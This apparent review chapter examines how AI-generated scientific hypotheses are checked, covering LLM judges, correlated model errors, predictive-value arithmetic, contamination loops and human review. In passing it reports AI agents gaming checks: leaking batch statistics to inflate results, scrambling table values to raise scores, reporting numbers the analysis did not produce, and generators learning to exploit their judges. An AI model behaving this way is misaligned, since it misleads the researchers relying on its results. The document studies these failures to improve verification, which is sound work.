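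Logs also do not help much when the system did exactly what it reported but the method was wrong. Miyai and colleagues describe such a case in a task where a program must tell familiar types of image from unfamiliar ones. Their coding agent adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch, the group of images that the program processes together. But each batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the adjustment leaked information about the answer and performance appeared to improve. The team says that experts in the field recognize this mistake at once. An auditor that only compared the paper with the logs would find no discrepancy, because the code ran properly and the numbers were real.

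### Do built-in checks help?

Some systems try to prevent false claims while they work, with encouraging results. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) addresses the problem of agents reporting numbers that their analysis did not produce. The pipeline reanalyzed X-ray observations of Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. All 14 quantities that Zhou compared with published values agreed to within three times the measurement uncertainty, though this is a fairly loose standard.

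In a run with weaker models, the pipeline recovered 12 of the 14 quantities and reported the other two as not measured. For a laboratory deciding what to test, a missing number is much less harmful than an invented one. However, the comparison covers a single, well-studied object, so it does not show how the pipeline would handle a question with no published answer.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) reports a double-blind study by Google in which 30 experts provided 450 reviews of papers by an extended version of Co-Scientist. The system's built-in reliability modules reduced hallucinated claims and plagiarism. The evidence is valuable because experts made the judgments. But if they judged from the finished papers alone, they could have missed the same hidden flaws that Luo and colleagues' auditor missed, so the study is better evidence about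 visible errors than about all errors.

ScientistOne has the most detailed results. As it drafts a paper, it tags every factual claim with a source, such as a line in the experiment log. Software confirms that the source exists and that the main score matches the recorded one. A language model then looks for exaggerations, contradictions and unfair comparisons, and the system rewrites or drops the claims that fail. Once the full text is ready, the system checks each claim against its source again.

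In the audit, none of this system's 337 references were invented, and its scores could be reproduced in all 12 papers checked. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 matched the log entry they cited. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as a memory size that the software misclassified as a result, and manual inspection found at most four real mismatches.

ScientistOne's own checker missed a misdescribed method in one of the system's 15 papers. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the program followed a fixed routing procedure and never called a language model. The checker also missed vague praise, such as calling a solution "near-optimal," because it had no number to compare with the claim.

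The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit, so the audit checks for the kinds of error that the system's design targets. It can also miss errors that it checks for. Its check for programs that raise their score by breaking the rules of the task flagged an AI-Researcher program that had scrambled the values in a table. A DeepScientist program used the same trick, but only two of five automated judgments flagged it, so the majority vote cleared it.

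Meng and colleagues' standard requires a paper's conclusions to follow from its evidence, but none of the four checks in their audit directly tests this. Kosmos links every statement to a source, yet experts refuted eight of its 19 synthesis statements. If the fibrosis group's generator kept such links, the biologist could quickly confirm that the studies and numbers on the page about protein X are real, but she would still have to judge whether they justify blocking the protein.

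## What happens when a validation agent picks a few hypotheses from thousands?

Even if a validation agent passes only a small share of false hypotheses, most of the hypotheses it gives a laboratory can still be false, because false hypotheses usually far outnumber true ones.

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 drug targets for liver fibrosis, and 20 of them would work. A validation agent with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent would pass 16 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 that wouldn't work. Its positive predictive value, the share of passed targets that would work, is 16/114, or 14 percent. The agent is still right about 898 of the 1,000 targets, so its developer could truthfully call it 90 percent accurate, although an agent that rejected every target would be 98 percent accurate.

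The next table keeps the agent the same and changes only the number of true hypotheses in the list.

| True hypotheses in 1,000 | True ones passed | False ones passed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% |

A developer who tests the agent on equal numbers of true and false hypotheses would therefore find that 89 percent of the hypotheses it accepts are true, while a laboratory with a long list of speculative targets might find that 14 percent are. POPPER's comparison with human analysts used an equal split, with nine true and nine false hypotheses.

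The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

In this example, the odds before the agent's check are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The agent's approval multiplies them by 0.80/0.10, or 8, which gives 8 to 49. Raising the sensitivity from 80 to 100 percent would lift the positive predictive value only from 14 to 17 percent, while cutting the false positive rate from 10 to 1 percent would lift it to 62 percent.

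Nobody knows the share of true hypotheses in a typical AI-generated list, but yields of about 2 percent do occur. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a paper about AI in formal mathematics, describes a project in which AI and then human experts screened 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The project classified 13 (1.9 percent) as addressed. The AI found seemingly new solutions to five, and the other eight had solutions already in the literature. This is only a loose comparison, because a conjecture the AI could not solve may still be true, and newer models would probably solve more.

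A positive predictive value of 14 percent can still be useful. If the group tests five targets picked at random, the chance that at least one works is about 10 percent when they come from the full list and 54 percent when they come from the 114 that passed. The agent therefore helps the group choose what to test, but treating a pass as a finding would be wrong about six times in seven.

### Proposing until something passes

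Because proposals are easy to generate, a developer might let the generator keep going until the agent accepts one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that if the agent sometimes accepts false answers, the chance that an accepted answer is right can't rise above the agent's positive predictive value, however many attempts the generator makes.

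Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts:

chance = positive predictive value × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here, s is the probability that a proposal passes, 11.4 percent for the fibrosis agent. The formula assumes that all proposals come from the same source and are equally likely to be true.

| Proposals | Chance that at least one is true | Chance that the group ends up with a true one |
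|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 14% |
| 200 | 98% | 14% |

After 200 proposals, the generator has almost certainly produced a true hypothesis, but the agent usually picks a false one instead.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect on programming tasks. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of hidden tests. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often faulty when a weaker model had written them. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

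Stroebl and colleagues then gave each working program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing, and for weak models with a high penalty it could be zero. One reason is that tasks needing many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. The same may be true of research topics. If the agent rejects 200 explanations of a disease before accepting one, the generator may produce few true explanations for that disease, which would put the group in the bottom row of the first table.

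The ceiling limits the chance that any one accepted hypothesis is true, but a laboratory can test several. A longer list of candidates would also yield more true hypotheses. With 10,000 targets instead of 1,000, the agent would pass 160 true ones and 980 false ones. But a group that can test only five would benefit from the longer list only if the agent can also rank the targets it passes.

### Why the highest scores are too high

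Most groups would test the five top-scored targets instead of picking five at random. Ranking usually improves the choice, but it also makes the chosen targets' scores misleading. A score reflects both the quality of a hypothesis and the agent's error, so the top-scored hypothesis is usually a good one that the agent also overrated.

For example, suppose the targets' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and both follow a bell curve. Then, on average, only a fifth of a target's lead in score reflects real quality.

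| Targets in the list | Top score, above average | True quality of that target, above average | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 7.2 points | 1.4 points | 5.8 points |

The longer list gives the group a better target, but also a more exaggerated score. If the group knows how large the errors typically are, it can correct for the exaggeration by shrinking the scores. The correction does not change the order of the targets, so it helps the group decide whether the top-scoring target is worth testing, but not which target is best.

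Real errors may be worse at the top of the list than a bell curve predicts. Iyengar shows that when a system always picks the highest score from a growing pool, its success rate approaches the share of right answers among the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all the hypotheses that pass. Suppose 12 of the 114 passed targets score above 9 out of 10. If six of them are true, each test of one of the 12 has a 50 percent chance of success. But if the agent gives its highest scores to any target that fits a popular theory, perhaps only one of the 12 is true. The chance is then 8 percent, and the group would do better to pick at random from all 114.

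A laboratory needs to know how often the agent's highest-scored hypotheses turn out to be true. A correlation across the whole list, most of which nobody will ever test, doesn't measure this.

### What happens when the generator learns to score well

So far, the false hypotheses have been ordinary mistakes. But a generator trained on the agent's scores may learn to exploit the agent's weaknesses instead of solving the task. Stroebl and colleagues warn of this risk for imperfect checks in general.

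Suppose training doubles the number of true targets from 20 to 40 in 1,000, but the false ones become more persuasive and the false positive rate rises from 10 to 40 percent. The agent now passes 32 true targets and 384 false ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True targets in 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| Targets passed | 114 | 416 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 8% |

The generator now proposes twice as many true targets, but a target that passes is less likely to be true. The share of its proposals that pass has more than tripled, which overstates the improvement. Training would help if it raised the number of true targets to 100 and the false positive rate only to 15 percent, because the positive predictive value would then be 37 percent. The pass rate alone is not enough to tell whether training has made passing targets more or less likely to be true.

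An agent's error rates can change even when the generator isn't trained on its scores. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that checks accepted a larger share of wrong answers when a more capable model had written them. Accepted programs from weaker models have still been found to be faulty more often, because weaker models write more wrong answers. For checks that give a score, Iyengar attributes the effect to the passing cutoff. A laboratory that switches to a newer generator should therefore remeasure the agent's error rates, and may need a stricter cutoff.

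### When accepted errors feed later rounds

Some systems also reuse the hypotheses the agent accepts, as background for new ones or as training data. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyzes this loop mathematically. In each round, a generator proposes candidates, a verifier accepts some, and the system stores the accepted ones, which change what the generator proposes next.

Their first result concerns the share of newly accepted candidates that are false. Let M be the probability that a proposal is true and not yet discovered, and U the probability that it is false. The remaining proposals repeat true hypotheses that the system already has. If r is the verifier's sensitivity and δ its false positive rate, then approximately:

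false share = δU / (rM + δU)

As the system finds the easy discoveries, M falls, but the verifier keeps accepting false candidates at the same rate. The next table uses a verifier with 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false positive rate, and a generator whose proposals are false 80 percent of the time.

| Proposals that are true and new | False share of new acceptances | False positive rate needed to keep that share at half |
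|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 2% | 83% | 2% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 0.2% |

A verifier that was good enough at the start becomes inadequate if its false positive rate stays the same, because each tenfold drop in new discoveries requires a tenfold cut in that rate. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

Their second result concerns a model in which each round of retraining raises the probability of candidates that score well given what the system has already accepted. If the probability of an accepted idea relative to an undiscovered one grows by 50 percent each round, it grows 58-fold in ten rounds. They prove that such a system may never find some true ideas that it could have reached at the start. If the accepted idea is false, retraining makes the system propose it, and perhaps related ideas, more and more often. For example, a system that wrongly accepted that protein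 X drives scarring could fill later rounds with ways to block protein X.

The system can limit this drift by pulling the generator back toward a fixed starting point after each round, for instance by mixing in the original training data. This lets the generator still propose other ideas, but it does not remove false hypotheses from the stored set.

These are proofs about a simplified system, not measurements of a real one. The main assumptions are that:

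- discoveries are separate items that are either valid or invalid
- proposals within a round are independent of each other, and so are the verifier's decisions on them
- each undiscovered true item is rare enough that one round seldom produces it twice
- a simple formula can stand in for retraining a neural network

The first formula also counts a false candidate each time the verifier accepts it but a true one only once, so it overstates the false share for a system that discards duplicates. And the false share won't necessarily rise if the generator's errors become rarer as fast as its new discoveries do. The trap is still a good reason not to let a system build on hypotheses that only an LLM judge has accepted. If the system stores only experimental results, the false positive rate that matters is the experiment's, which is usually much lower.

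### Does a second model help?

One remedy is to have a second model check what the first one passed. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would pass 80 percent of the 16 true targets and 10 percent of the 98 false ones, leaving 12.8 true and 9.8 false on average. The positive predictive value would rise from 14 to 57 percent.

But the first model has already wrongly passed the false targets that reach the second, and the second may pass them for the same reason. If the second model passes 90 percent of the first model's true positives and 60 percent of its false positives, 14.4 true and 58.8 false targets remain, for a positive predictive value of 20 percent. A group that assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect more than half of its targets to work, but four in five would fail.

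Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent models would both accept by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. They measured this correlation by having 15 open models from five families judge whether statements with known answers were true. The average was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The next table applies these figures to the 1,000 fibrosis targets and assumes that mistakes about true targets are equally correlated.

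| Correlation between errors | True targets passed by both | False targets passed by both | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 13.6 | 32.7 | 29% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 14.0 | 41.6 | 25% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

Adding a second model from another family would thus double the positive predictive value, but a second model from the same family would provide most of that gain. In the study itself, using models from different families did not consistently change how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of models mattered much more than whether they came from the same family.

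A second model's accuracy often matters more than whether it comes from a different family. The formula gives a positive predictive value of 33 percent for a second model from the same family with a false positive rate of 5 percent, and 29 percent for one from another family with a rate of 10 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show both models a claim and its opposite, such as "blocking protein X slows scarring" and "blocking protein X does not slow scarring." If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as being right.

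### Better models make more similar mistakes

Many language models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different companies and designs.

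Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They also had nine LLM judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. After adjusting for accuracy, they still found that the judges favored models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

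The similarity also affects true hypotheses. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer differs. A judge might likewise reject a true hypothesis about protein X if the hypothesis contradicts the judge's own mistaken answer about the protein.

Stronger models also make fewer errors, and the number of shared errors depends on both this trend and the error rate, so the trend alone does not make them worse checkers. The models in the two studies are now old and mostly answered exam-style questions, but shared errors also appear in forecasts of real experiments. The agents that ranked unpublished laboratory results agreed with each other more than with the measurements.

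Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items, each asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges and ρ the correlation:

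k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of judges like the panel's nine models would be only as informative as about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right for 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge was right for 71.8 percent. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Unanimity was informative, but far less so than it would be among independent judges, who would almost never all be wrong together. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so the models may have had a defensible reading in some of the cases where they shared an error.

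Extra votes can even make the selection worse. Among the mathematics answers Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong ones were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote reinforces whatever verdict most judges give, and it lowers the positive predictive value if it increases the acceptance of false answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of true ones. Iyengar found that LLM judges met this condition on one benchmark of mathematics problems, but not on the science questions of GPQA. If a vote raised the fibrosis agent's sensitivity from 80 to 85 percent and its false positive rate from 10 to 12 percent, for example, the positive predictive value would fall from 14 to 13 percent.

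### A second model as a fault-finder

Second models have done better when asked to find specific errors than when asked for a verdict. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (43 percent), while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57 percent).

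The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The mixed pair found only 4 percentage points more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Opus and GPT-5.4 also tended to miss the same errors. Together they found 85, but would have found about 96 if their reviews had been independent. Song matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors automatically and did not check the matches by hand. The 57 percent figure also comes from a pair of reviews that was among the best of several possible pairs.

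In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models audit 16 small research projects, seven of them defective, using each project's code, logs and report. One project contained a real bug that divided the errors in each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. Claude Sonnet missed it in all six attempts, so asking the same model again did not help. OpenAI's Codex caught it every time, along with the other six defects, and raised no false alarms.

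Claude Haiku, a smaller model from Sonnet's family, also caught the bug every time, even though it had written the faulty project. So the auditor did not need to come from a different family to catch this bug, and the model that made the error could also find it. But seven defects are too few to rank the auditors, especially since every model caught the five that were planted.

Yang and colleagues also ran simple programs that compare the numbers in a report with the logs and look for suspicious code. The programs flagged five of the seven defective projects, one of them for the wrong reason, and two sound projects. They missed the division bug and a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. Because the programs made different kinds of mistakes from the models, they can help as a second check.

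For the 114 targets that pass a first LLM judge, a test against patient data may therefore be a better second check than another judge. Random noise in the measurements should not favor the claims that language models rate as plausible. A judge and a data test would still share some errors, because a language model may also choose the test, and bias in the data may have shaped the papers the model learned from. None of these studies measured how often both checks pass the same false hypothesis.

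## What do scientists in the loop add, and where do they fail?

The second check can also be a person. In the best-known cases where AI-generated hypotheses reached a laboratory, scientists did much more than approve the machine's choices. *Nature* published two of these cases, Co-Scientist and Robin, on May 19, 2026. Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, proposes drugs for a disease and analyzes the results of testing them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams emphasize that a scientist would always be in the loop. Their 2025 preprints describe what the scientists did.

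### Who chose Co-Scientist's experiments?

Scientists set the goals for Co-Scientist and decided which of its proposals to test. Gottweis and colleagues report these laboratory results:

| Project | What the experts chose from | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia drugs with earlier evidence | The 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 | 3 |
| Leukemia drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 1 |
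| Targets for liver fibrosis | 15 top-ranked hypotheses | 3 | 2 |

"Worked" means that a drug reduced the survival of leukemia cells, or that drugs aimed at a target reduced signs of scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In the first project, oncologists favored drugs that act on several of the cancer's pathways at once. In the second, which was meant to show what the system could do without oversight, experts still excluded drugs with earlier data before taking the top three. The one that worked, KIRA6, halved the survival of one line of leukemia cells at 13 nanomolar. Halving survival in two other lines took about 40 and 60 times that concentration.

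The liver result also changes how to interpret Gary Peltz's contest with Co-Scientist. Experts had apparently helped choose the system's entries, so Peltz was competing against a machine with human help.

Six successes in 11 tests are encouraging, but we can't judge the ranking from them, because the reported tests cover only highly ranked candidates that an expert then chose. Measuring what the oncologists added would require testing some of the 25 leukemia drugs they passed over.

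In a broader search across 33 types of cancer, an oncologist removed implausible proposals before six colleagues rated the remaining 78. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this screening may partly explain the high ratings. The oncologist rejected pamidronate, for example. Patients whose cancer had spread to their bones did better on it, but the oncologist recognized that it mainly prevented fractures and other bone problems and did not act on the cancer itself. A validation agent that only checked whether patients did better on the drug would have found real support for a bad hypothesis.

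In a separate project, scientists asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding, but the scientists had supplied a well-posed question, a page of background and two relevant papers, and they knew that an answer existed.

### Robin's tests

In *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers chose the disease and left most of the scientific choices to the system. The disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test, and an LLM judge ranked them. The top-ranked test measured whether a drug helps cells at the back of the eye engulf debris. Robin then suggested 30 existing drugs, the judge ranked them, and the researchers tested the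 top five.

One of the five, Y-27632, helped the cells. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already approved in Japan. The second success is not independent of the first, because both drugs block the same enzyme. Robin's literature search had also found a paper reporting that Y-27632 has this effect.

It is unclear how many drugs failed. The preprint's main text names only Y-27632 and ripasudil as successes and gives no count of failures. It also describes five treatments in the first round, while *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives ten. The preprint's materials list fits the higher figure, since it contains 20 treatments, counting a two-drug combination as one. The two named successes therefore came from either 15 or 20 tests. An update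 from May 2026 also highlights KL001, a drug from that list, and reports tests in primary human cells.

People did more than carry out Robin's instructions, although Rodriques and colleagues call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven." Robin proposed feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. Robin's data analysis agent also depended heavily on prompts written by experts.

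A scientist also repeated the analysis, and Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, reported that human analysts confirmed the agent's conclusions. Both analyses showed that ripasudil increased engulfing, but the agent found a 7.5-fold increase and the scientist only a 1.75-fold one. The preprint describes the two methods as similar, apart from a background correction that made little difference, so the reason for the gap is unclear. A laboratory that pursued only drugs with at least a twofold effect would have kept ripasudil if it had used the agent's figure, but dropped it if it had used the scientist's.

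The claim also became more modest before publication. The preprint's abstract described "a novel treatment," while the *Nature* abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates." The second description is more accurate because the drug still needs further preclinical tests and clinical trials for this disease.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

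On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new molecular biology laboratory. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' role in the discovery as "only high-level direction." They asked the agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave them a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

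*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. One report described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system adapted for gene editing. An agent noticed the repeats during a detour, while reading raw DNA near an unusual enzyme. A system that only ranked a fixed list of candidates might have missed them.

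In the first round of checking, one agent ran each task and a second reviewed it. Both used Claude Mythos 5, so they may have shared blind spots. Anthropic's scientists then confirmed part of the pattern in the laboratory, showing that cells transcribe the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does.

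The company's own staff ran these tests. In an earlier project to design proteins that bind to a target, two outside firms made and tested Claude's designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Outside testing is stronger evidence because the testers have less stake in the result.

Other biologists soon checked the claims in a different way. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that Anthropic's claims angered some of them. Critics pointed to earlier research and accused the company of exaggeration. One widely shared post argued that finding a cluster of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part. These critics mostly disputed how much the finding matters, which testing the RNAs cannot settle.

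### What experts know that a score leaves out

Experts know about unpublished failures, and Gottweis and colleagues note that experienced scientists may use this knowledge to decide what to try next. If a neighboring laboratory spent a year blocking protein X without success, the fibrosis group's biologist may have heard about it at a conference. According to Clinical Laboratory International, both *Nature* papers list better access to negative and unpublished results as a priority.

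Experts also have a sense of which results would matter. The oncologists looked for drugs that act on several pathways because those pathways are involved in relapse and resistance to treatment. Another drug might kill leukemia cells in a dish just as well through a mechanism the cancer can easily evade, but it would be less useful to patients.

Whether a test is feasible depends on the laboratory. A validation agent may correctly rate a test as possible in principle without having the information that the supplier is out of stock or that the only person who can grow the cells is on leave. According to research cited by Ding and colleagues, one reason current agents are not built for autonomous discovery is that they lack tacit laboratory knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down.

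Scientists can pass some of this expertise on to a model. The group could give its agent an inventory, a budget and notes on its own failed experiments. Robin's developers had experts compare pairs of drug proposals, then used another model to turn the experts' choices into instructions for the LLM judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. If the list contained 30 drugs, the expected overlap by chance would be about 3.3.

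Responsibility for the decision is harder to pass on. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) states that users are responsible for any decisions they base on the system's outputs. If the fibrosis group spends its year on five bad targets, its leader has to explain that to the funder, so she has a reason to check the agent's work, though she may not check it well.

### When the checker follows the machine

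People are inconsistent even without an AI's influence. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pair of drug proposals again, the experts made the same choice 61 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the LLM judge. Suppose each pair has one proposal that an expert tends to prefer, and that the expert picks it with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then:

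p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.61, p must be about 0.73, so the expert would depart from their own usual preference about a quarter of the time. For the judge, p is about 0.94, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

A person who sees the machine's verdict may also accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

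| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The difference between the columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates how far wrong suggestions lowered people's performance below their unaided level.

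Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians trained in using AI diagnostic advice from a language model. Those who received only correct advice averaged 85 percent, while those whose advice contained errors in three of six cases averaged 73 percent.

One remedy is to have experts record their own judgment before they see the AI's, because a number shown first can pull later estimates toward it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore helps only if the AI is wrong often enough.

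Whether clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own made little difference in *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians by Everett and colleagues. Those who saw it before averaged 85 percent and those who saw it after averaged 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using conventional resources, who averaged 75 percent. For both groups, the AI system also summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, which may have mattered more than the order.

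Fluent, detailed text can also make a claim more convincing than it should be. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The participants were not scientists judging their own field, so the effect on experts may be smaller. But in the study by Si and colleagues, experts who read written AI ideas also rated them much higher than did the reviewers who later saw the results. A polished page about protein X could influence both the LLM judge and the biologist who checks it.

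### Do people and AI do better together?

A person working with a validation agent may make a worse decision than the better of the two would make alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. There were losses in tasks that required a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something.

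A 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues shows how this can happen. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on difficult diagnostic cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 gained little from it and gave its output too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

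In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of either group of clinicians working with it. A well-designed arrangement can therefore bring people close to the AI's level, but the trial did not show that the clinicians improved on the AI's performance.

These results do not mean that the fibrosis group should leave out its biologist. Diagnostic cases have known answers and include all the relevant information, but the biologist may know something about protein X that the agent cannot find out. Combining their judgments has the most to gain in that situation. Combining two separate judgments by formula may also work better than showing one to the other judge. For example, combined human and GPT-4 forecasts of survey experiment results were more accurate than either alone.

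### Three ways to divide the work

Developers outside science have faced the same problem. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams, covering fields from banking to healthcare. In the survey, 74 percent of deployed agents relied on people to check outputs, and 52 percent used an LLM judge. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the 74 percent represents 23 systems, and the true share could plausibly be between 57 and 86 percent. The data come from 2025, and the respondents were probably concentrated in the researchers' professional networks.

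Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human review. The judge gives each output a confidence score, and experts check the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams prepares insurance approvals for clinicians and, like a laboratory, often learns about its mistakes only much later.

To compare this arrangement with simpler ones, take the earlier list of 1,000 fibrosis targets, of which 20 would work. The validation agent passes 114 targets, including 98 that would not work, and wrongly rejects four that would. Suppose it marks 150 targets as uncertain, including 64 of the 98 false passes and two of the four wrong rejections. A biologist needs 20 minutes per target.

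| What the biologist reviews | Targets | Hours | False passes she sees | Wrongly rejected targets she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 333 | 98 | 4 |
| What the agent passes | 114 | 38 | 98 | 0 |
| Uncertain targets and 50 random others | 200 | 67 | about 66 | about 2 |

Reviewing everything takes 295 hours more than reviewing only what passed, and lets her see four more true targets. That is about 74 hours per additional target, which could be worthwhile if a good target is rare and valuable enough.

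For screening hypotheses, the third arrangement, reviewing uncertain cases, takes more expert time than the second and exposes fewer false passes. A filter that rejects nine hypotheses in ten leaves only a short list of passes to review. The third arrangement suits insurance approvals better because most outputs there are meant to be used, so reviewing every pass would mean reviewing nearly everything. The group would have more reason to review uncertain cases if it worried about losing unusual ideas, since the agent may be unsure about those.

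The third arrangement also depends on the agent's confidence being lower where it is more likely to be wrong. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, models' ratings of whether they could predict a result did not separate their right answers from their wrong ones. If the fibrosis agent's confidence were equally uninformative, scientists reviewing 200 targets would find only about 20 of the 98 false passes.

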